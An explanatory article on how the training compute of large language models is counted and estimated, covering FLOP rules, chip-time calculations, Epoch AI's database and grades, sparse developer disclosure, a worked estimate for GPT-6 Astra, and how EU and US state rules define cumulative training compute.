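# How much compute large language models use in training and inference: the survey evidence and the trends

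## What compute is and who has counted it

In artificial intelligence, compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to create a model or run it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need very large amounts of it, and the European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that need closer regulation. Few developers publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from what companies do reveal. Most public knowledge of compute therefore comes from surveys: collections of estimates, reviews of published papers, questionnaires to researchers, and calculations based on chip sales, electricity and spending.

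### What a language model calculates

A language model is a very long formula. The computer first cuts a text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, combining them with another set of numbers, the model's parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again for the next one. This use of a finished model is called inference.

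Training sets the model's parameters. They start as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in real text, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. It adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats the process on more text. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, leading models have processed tens of trillions of tokens in training runs of more than 100 days.

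Predicting and correcting both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so training and inference can be measured in the same unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a documentation page from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, counts this pair as two FLOP and the backward calculation as twice as many FLOP as the forward one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, therefore performs about 810 billion FLOP per token during inference and about 2.4 trillion per token during training. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count.

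### Work, speed and capacity

FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does it. The two are easy to confuse, especially because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed.

A chip's advertised speed depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. The Construction Physics newsletter article *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives figures for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 reaches at most 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Its listed speed is 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers, but these two figures assume that many of the numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them. This is almost never possible in training, where the usable peak is about half the listed speed.

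GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If an H100 chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, one chip running constantly at peak would need about 670 years to do this, and 10,000 would need 25 days. Real clusters run well below peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak they achieve is called utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the usual range for large training runs. At 40 percent, the 10,000 chips would need about two months. Utilisation does not change the FLOP count. Epoch also does not adjust the count for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

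Data centers hold many kinds of chips, so analysts express their total capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this H100-equivalent, or H100e, as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, including operations on zeros, divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. The largest data center known in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100e. H100e measures theoretical peak speed, so two data centers with the same H100e may do different amounts of real work.

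### Powers of ten and rates of growth

Training compute varies so widely that writers express it in powers of ten, also called orders of magnitude (OOM). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4 took about 9,000 times as much, a difference of nearly four OOM. On a chart with an ordinary axis that included GPT-4, GPT-2 would look like zero. Charts of compute therefore nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten or a thousand. A quantity that grows by the same multiple every year forms a straight line on such a chart, and a larger multiple makes the line steeper. Large errors also look small on a logarithmic axis. An estimate that is three times too high sits only about half a power of ten above its correct place, and a factor of three is the margin that Epoch allows for its most reliable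 estimates.

Growth in compute can be expressed in three equivalent ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, here meaning the top five, grows by a factor of 5 per year, doubles every 5.2 months, or grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. The number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor (log 5 = 0.70). The doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor (12 × 0.301 / 0.699 = 5.2).

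The conversions matter because sources mix the forms, and because differences that look small compound. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter as AI chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 per year since 2024. It estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, a period that includes the steep rise of 2023.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
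|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (frontier training compute) | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 3,100× |
| 3.3× (total chip capacity) | 7.0 months | 0.52 | about 390× |
| 2.5× (chips sold per quarter) | 9.1 months | 0.40 | about 98× |

### Datasets, reviews, questionnaires and accounts

The evidence that other reports quote most often is Epoch AI's public database of machine-learning systems, which goes back to 1950. It had more than 3,200 entries at one count, 3,545 on 13 June 2026 and more than 3,700 at a later count. Staff find candidates through literature reviews, conference proceedings, press releases and a weekly automated web search. They record each model's parameters, training data, hardware and training compute, copying the compute figure where the developer gives one and estimating it otherwise.

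Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a notable model as one that advanced the state of the art, cost over a million dollars to train (or 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is more), had over a million monthly users, mattered historically, or collected more than 5,000 citations. The database's front page gives the citation threshold as 1,000. Staff can also admit models at their discretion, and where a family comes in several sizes they prefer the one that used the most compute. Coverage is most extensive for language models since 2018, with 1,801 entries, compared with 131 for 2010 to 2018. The database is therefore a much better guide to the large, well-known language models of recent years than to the typical model. It also records only what went into particular announced models, so it omits most failed experiments and all the compute used to serve users.

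Literature reviews survey papers instead of models, so they include the work of ordinary researchers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched eight leading conferences for 2022 to 2024 and found 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The median paper used four graphics chips (GPUs), while the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Only 16.5 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the counts were extracted with a small language model that missed some of them. In a test set of 312 papers, it found a GPU count in 116, while human readers found one in 172.

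The same study sent a questionnaire to 229 first authors. For 140 papers, it was possible to compare the number of GPUs the author reported using with the number in the paper. The author's number was higher for 46.4 percent of these papers, lower for 15 percent, and the same for the rest. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper or had reported only the configuration used for most of them. Published figures therefore tend to understate the compute used in research.

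An earlier questionnaire, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers what limits their work. Its peer-reviewed version, *Resource Democratization*, reports that more than 500 participants worried more about talent and data than about compute, except those who already used a lot of it. Questionnaires can reveal habits and unpublished work that no dataset records, but they provide little information about the largest training runs. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, academic authors outnumbered industry authors by more than seven to one.

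Some accounts use chip and financial data to estimate total compute. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's reported revenue from AI computing ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025), divides it among chip types using earnings commentary, and then divides by estimated prices. Epoch's estimates can be compared with shipments announced by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that up to October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next outside China, while Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. For most of Epoch's chip estimates, the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom, which is a much narrower range than for a typical closed model's training compute.

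Disclosed figures for power and spending can also be used to estimate a single company's compute. From such figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. These totals do not show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Totals also depend on complete counts, and lists of individual clusters are incomplete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity.

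### How many models come with a published figure

Developers have reported training compute for almost no recent frontier models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it marks the figure for only one, Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer. For eight of the 33, it gives no number, only a judgement that they must be above that threshold.

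Coverage has worsened since. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) samples 62 systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, whose parameters the developers keep private, 19 did not have even an outside estimate, including every closed release of 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had one. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, since disclosure depends on who built a model, when, and on what terms. A trend fitted only to models with estimates gives open models increasing weight in its latest years.

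Compute estimates exist for open models chiefly because outsiders can calculate them from the parameter count and the amount of training text. Developers of open models seldom disclose much more about compute itself than developers of closed models do. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 open releases or groups of releases against a fixed standard and found that two adequately reported the compute used in the final training run. The standard is strict, and some of the others stated GPU-hours without saying which stage of training these covered.

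In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers and found that training compute was among the subjects they were least open about. AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stanford HAI finds it reassuring that outsiders can estimate training compute even when developers withhold it, but their ability to do so is limited. The estimates depend on parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times, and Stanford HAI reports in the same chapter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing these for several of their largest models.

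### One dataset under many reports

Several sources give similar figures for compute, but their agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are right, because they draw on Epoch AI's work. The AI Index takes its charts of models and training compute from a copy of Epoch's database dated 12 February 2026, and cautions that the selection is not a census. It also reports that world AI capacity reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), growing 3.3-fold a year, with Nvidia supplying over 60 percent. The growth rate and Nvidia share match Epoch's own. The United Nations University (UNU) repeats the AI Index's figures, so it reports Epoch's estimate at third hand.

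Academic studies also rely on Epoch's data. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) and *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), two studies of AI's energy use and emissions, both use Epoch's notable models. Costa's compute values come from Epoch and from a processed version of its data on Our World in Data. Epoch AI also lists the UK government among those who cite its research. If Epoch has misjudged a model, the error carries over into all of this work, so agreement among these sources is not additional evidence.

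Disagreement between figures can mislead in the same way. The AI Index's full chapter lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while its web summary gives 59 and 35. Epoch continually adds models to its database, so copies taken on different dates will differ even if no one has remeasured anything.

An independent check on an estimate must start from different evidence. Huang's shipment figures provided such a check for the chip accounts because they came from Nvidia's sales and did not depend on Epoch's assumptions about prices. For a single model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own record of the training run.

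## How the training compute of one model is estimated

For most models in its database, Epoch AI has to estimate the training compute. Its staff prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. When they don't have those two numbers, they multiply the number of chips by the chips' speed and running time. If the developer discloses almost nothing, they infer the compute from the model's scores on standard tests.

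### Counting the operations

Each parameter costs two FLOP per token in the forward pass, the calculation from the text to the prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much because it produces two results at each layer. The program calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer below needs that second result. Each of the two costs about as much as the forward pass. The total for each parameter and token is therefore 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP:

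Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The training token count includes repeats, so a text that the model processes three times during training counts three times. Units also matter when applying the rule, because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI doubles those figures to match chipmakers, who count the pair as two when they state a chip's speed.

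The rule is an approximation. Epoch's documentation shows how good it is using the translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Epoch adds up the arithmetic layer by layer to get 310 million FLOP per token for the forward pass, triples this for training, and multiplies by the number of tokens to get 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

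The short rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38 percent too high. It overcounts because about 62 million of those parameters are in the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, where the program only looks up a row and multiplies nothing. Without them the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, within 3 percent of the detailed count. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables are a percent of the total or less, so excluding them barely changes the estimate.

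The rule also leaves out the work that a transformer's attention layers do to compare each token with the others in the same passage. This work grows with the length of the passage, although it involves no extra parameters. It came to about 3 percent of the attention arithmetic in the 2017 model, whose passages averaged 20 tokens. Developers now train on passages of thousands of tokens, so the rule undercounts the compute of large recent models by somewhat more than that.

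Applying the rule to all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can cause a much larger error. Some layers of such a model consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them to process each token. The parameter count in the rule should therefore include only the parameters used for each token, called the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using all 671 billion would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

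### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time already multiplied together, in chip-days or chip-hours. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generates pictures the way a language model generates text, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100, Nvidia's main data-center chip at the time, has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the date and the size of the company, and assumed a typical utilisation of 30 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

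Utilisation here covers only the operations that the counting rule includes. Training programs repeat some of the forward pass to save memory, and these repeated operations are not counted, so they lower the utilisation figure even though the chips are busy. Outsiders can measure utilisation on rented machines, and *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports measurements from more than 2,000 H100s. For somebody else's training run, outsiders usually have to assume it, which is why Epoch prefers to count operations where it can. The assumption adds only modest error, since the top of the usual 30 to 50 percent range is 1.7 times the bottom.

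The number of chips and the length of the run can be much less certain. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate suggested 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Epoch estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low ends gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the two high ends gives 16.5 million, 4.6 times as many. The likely range is narrower, because each input has only a one-in-ten chance of falling below its low end and the same chance of exceeding its high end, and both are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

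### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 calculated both ways

The counting method uses parameters and tokens, and the hardware method uses chips and hours. A few developers have published all four figures, so the two methods can be compared. The usual comparison divides the counted operations by the maximum number the chips could have performed in the reported time. The result is the utilisation at which the two methods agree. If it is far outside the usual range, one of the inputs is wrong.

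Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. All of its 405 billion parameters are active, so the estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's model card, the fact sheet it published with the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours, so the implied utilisation is 34 percent.

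For DeepSeek-V3, the count is 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H800 matches the H100's speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but has slower connections to other chips.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
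|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations counted | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Operations possible at 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | 34% | 33% |
| Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak | 17% | 17% |

A different row of the table applies to each model, although their figures look nearly identical. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers, so its utilisation is 34 percent, near the bottom of the usual range. Meta's technical report gives 38 to 43 percent for its training configurations. Interruptions probably explain much of the difference, because the chip-hour count includes time spent restarting failed runs.

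DeepSeek did most of its heaviest arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and it achieved 17 percent of that 8-bit speed. The H800's slow connections, the large amount of data a mixture-of-experts model has to move between chips, and the calculations DeepSeek kept in 16 bits or more would all tend to lower this figure. It is also low because it counts only the arithmetic for pretraining, which used the 14.8 trillion tokens, but includes the hours from later stages. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million hours, and counting only those hours raises the 16-bit figure from 33 to 35 percent and the 8-bit figure by less than one point.

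The number format matters more than the exact utilisation. An outsider who knew DeepSeek's chips and hours but not its token count could estimate the compute by assuming a utilisation of 30 to 50 percent. With the 8-bit peak, which is the correct one, the estimate would be 6 × 10²⁴ to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two to three times the figure calculated from the token count. With the 16-bit peak, it would be 3 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes that figure even though the format is wrong. The 30 to 50 percent range describes 16-bit runs fairly well, but it is doubtful for 8-bit runs, at least on the evidence of this one model.

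The comparison is good at exposing large errors, but smaller ones would go unnoticed. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak and three times what they could have done with 8-bit numbers. If Meta had used twice as many tokens as it stated, Llama's implied utilisation would be 69 percent, well above what large runs usually achieve. The comparison also gives limited protection against a developer who wants to mislead, because the developer supplied all the inputs.

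### Inferring compute from test scores

Many developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. In those cases, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, such as MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BigCodeBench (programming). It can do this because, within one family of models, more training compute leads to higher scores in a fairly regular way.

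Epoch collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, including Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, which levels off near a perfect score. It then uses the curve to estimate a model's unknown training compute from its score. Using several benchmarks gives a steadier estimate than using one. Epoch tests the method by leaving out some known results and checking that the estimates stay reasonable. It also combines the estimate with anything it knows about the developer's computing resources.

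In the simplest S-shaped curve, with s for the score as a fraction and x for the base-10 logarithm of the compute, the backward step is:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

Here m is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, in FLOP, at which models score 50 percent, and k is the steepness of the curve. On an invented benchmark with m = 25 and k = 2, a model that scores 50 percent would have used 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that scores 53 percent about 15 percent more. Near the top of the curve, a three-point gain from 95 to 98 percent corresponds to three times as much compute. A few badly worded questions can shift a score by that much. The formula gives no estimate for a score of 100 percent, because the curve never reaches it.

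Another problem is that a company with cleaner data or a better training procedure gets a higher score from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute used to train its model. Epoch therefore fits the curve only to models of similar efficiency. When it estimated compute for the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Estimates of this kind are unsuitable for studying how benchmark scores depend on compute, and Epoch advises researchers to exclude them. Each estimated model lies on the fitted curve because Epoch put it there, so including such models makes the relationship look tighter than the measurements justify. Including them would also hide progress in training methods. If a model scored well because its developer found a better method, the data would show it as having used more compute, and a researcher would attribute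 the improvement to compute. The database has a field that records how Epoch reached each compute figure, so users can filter these entries out.

### An estimate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and did not publish its training compute. Outsiders cannot count the operations because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Brockman declined to discuss the architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Test scores provide little evidence either. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96 percent on the hardest part of GPQA and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test, and scores that high barely change, if at all, with more compute.

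OpenAI disclosed more about the hardware. It said its largest training run so far used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Franzen reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark linked this number to pretraining, so it may not apply to the reinforcement learning that followed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the chips were Grace Blackwell, one generation newer than the H100.

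Huang wrote on X of "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The plausible reading is "more than 100,000 GPUs", as Brockman told Stratechery. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took the post in one passage to mean 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs. At about 140 kilowatts a rack, they would need 14 gigawatts of power, about 15 times what the largest AI data centers have today.

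The chip's speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster of about 3.7 million of these GPUs with a total speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or roughly 5,400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. This is close to the chip's 8-bit peak of about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is twice its 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion. OpenAI has not said which format it used.

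The length of the run is the least well-supported input. OpenAI, Brockman and Huang did not give one. The Argentine news site Infobae states that training lasted 90 to 120 days but names no source. Its estimate that the run cost $500 million to $1 billion follows from that duration, so it is not separate evidence for it. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $540 million for 90 days, and at $3.50 they cost $1.01 billion for 120 days. Infobae therefore probably assumed a conventional duration. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

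The knowledge cutoff and release date give a rough check on the length of the training run. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's knowledge ends in April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. If OpenAI began training only after it had collected its last text, a 120-day run would have ended between 30 July and 28 August. That leaves one to five weeks for the later stages of training and for safety testing, which OpenAI had extended. So either the run was shorter, or it began before April and OpenAI added newer text along the way. The dates don't show which.

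The table shows what 100,000 GPUs would have done in 90 and in 120 days. The row with 17 percent applies DeepSeek-V3's utilisation.

| Number format | Utilisation | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit | 50% | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit | 17% | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 30% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit | 50% | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

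The highest figure is 4.4 times the lowest. A New York Times estimate falls inside this range. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that repeats the newspaper's numbers, gives "nearly an octillion" (10²⁷) calculations for Astra, fifty million times the 18 quintillion that GPT-1 needed in 2018. That multiple works out to about 9 × 10²⁶.

A 16-bit run at the middle of the ranges, 105 days at 40 percent utilisation, gives 9.1 × 10²⁶, almost exactly the newspaper's estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Parekh does not explain how the Times made its estimate. If its reporters started from the same 100,000 GPUs and the usual assumptions, they would have reached the same answer whether or not the assumptions were right. Epoch's hypothetical cluster, with 8-bit speed and 30 percent utilisation, would give a higher estimate, about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 100-day run.

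No one has confirmed the duration, so the range should allow for runs shorter than 90 days and longer than 120. DeepSeek-V3 took about 57 days on 2,048 chips, and Epoch's upper figure for GPT-4.5 is 165 days. With those two durations and the other assumptions in the table, Astra's compute lies between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The true figure is more likely to be near the middle of this tenfold range, around 10²⁷, than at either end. "More than 100,000" could also mean a larger cluster, which would move the whole range up.

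Another published rule of thumb is consistent with this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch researcher says that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, in a discussion that uses the H100 as the standard chip. At 16 bits, 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs are about as fast as 250,000 H100s. New hardware may also run less smoothly. Patel and Nishball discuss the unreliability of Grace Blackwell systems in their comparison, and Brockman agreed when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that the latest Nvidia machines had been hard to get working. This makes the lower half of the range somewhat more plausible than the upper half.

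### How Epoch grades its estimates

Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three grades. Each grade defines a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Margin in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

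The margins of error are factors of about 3, 10 and 30. They are expressed as factors because errors in the inputs multiply. If the estimates of training duration and number of chips are both double the true values, the compute estimate is four times too high.

The grade depends on what Epoch had to assume. A figure is Confident if the developer reported it or if it follows from published inputs without guessing. An estimate in which only the utilisation is unknown is also Confident, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded Likely. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and those details could change the result by a factor of four.

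The Confident grade therefore covers figures of quite different quality. Llama 3.1's compute can be calculated from published inputs to within perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but the grade allows for anything from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single grade also covers a model's training compute, parameter count and training dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented compute can have a low grade because its parameter count is a guess, so researchers who keep only the Confident entries will lose some good compute figures.

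The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the lowest grade, although its arithmetic is no worse than in the other examples. According to leaked details that Transformer attributes to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips could have done 6.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, the total would be between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's figure corresponds to 31 to 35 percent utilisation. If the leak is right, the estimate is probably within a factor of two.

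Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate Speculative, the category with the widest error range, because the leak behind it may be wrong. OpenAI has never published the number of chips or the length of the run, so Epoch AI had only secondhand reporting for both. The range for GPT-4 is 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its lower part is below 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For GPT-4 to have been below the threshold, the leaked chip-days would have to be about twice the true number.

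## What counts as part of training

Judging whether GPT-4 is above the EU threshold depends on a leak about its chips. For newer models, the answer also depends on which stages of training are counted. A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, which has usually taken most of the compute. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, and improves it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

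Developers also use compute in less obvious ways. They may generate some of the training text with another model (synthetic data), train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), start from the parameters of an older model, or abandon a run before it finishes.

### Three sets of rules

Epoch AI records a model's total training compute, including the compute used to train any pretrained base model the developer built on, and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if the developer clearly took a pretrained model and trained it further in a distinct phase. Reinforcement learning fits this description, although Epoch's estimation page has no specific rule for it. It is also unclear from the page whether the total includes the fine-tuning figure.

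Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The act refers to "cumulative" compute, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent, which is much tighter than the factor of three Epoch allows for its best estimates. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

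The Commission uses a narrower count for its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose. That count includes only compute that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters.

California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. New York's governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January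 2027.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Work | Epoch AI | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the base model | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Separate column | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | No specific rule; fits the definition of fine-tuning | Included under the general rule | Included by name |
| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Included, with discarded samples | Not named |
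| Training of the larger model in distillation | No specific rule | Excluded | Not named |
| Abandoned runs | No specific rule | Excluded if only lessons remain | Not named |
| Several releases from one base model | Base model included in each | All one model | Original run included in each |

These rules may change. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged it to, but that it had not committed to an update by April 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to revise the state's definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered. They often could not verify this under a compute threshold, because developers keep the necessary figures private.

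### Text that models write

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining because the model has to generate the text before training on it. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, for a total of 8, which is a third more than the usual counting rule gives. If the training program discards some of the attempts, the compute per token trained on is even higher.

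The Commission's guidelines do not name reinforcement learning in their list of what to count, but their general rule covers it because both writing the attempts and adjusting the parameters contribute to what the model can do. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, an auxiliary model that scores the attempts. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer could argue that only the adjustments count, which would mean 6 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 8. The state laws include "computing for" reinforcement learning. The ordinary meaning of that phrase also covers writing the attempts, but neither law states this explicitly.

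Synthetic data raises the same issue, except that the text is often generated by a different model from the one being trained. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to distinguish that data from other public text.

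Generating synthetic text can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it once takes 6, so generation takes more compute whenever the generating model has more than three times as many active parameters as the model being trained. Generating a token with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 billion FLOP, while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, on that token takes 222 billion. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generation takes 36 times as much compute as training on the text that is kept. Generation may still add little to the model's total compute, because synthetic text may be only a small part of the training data.

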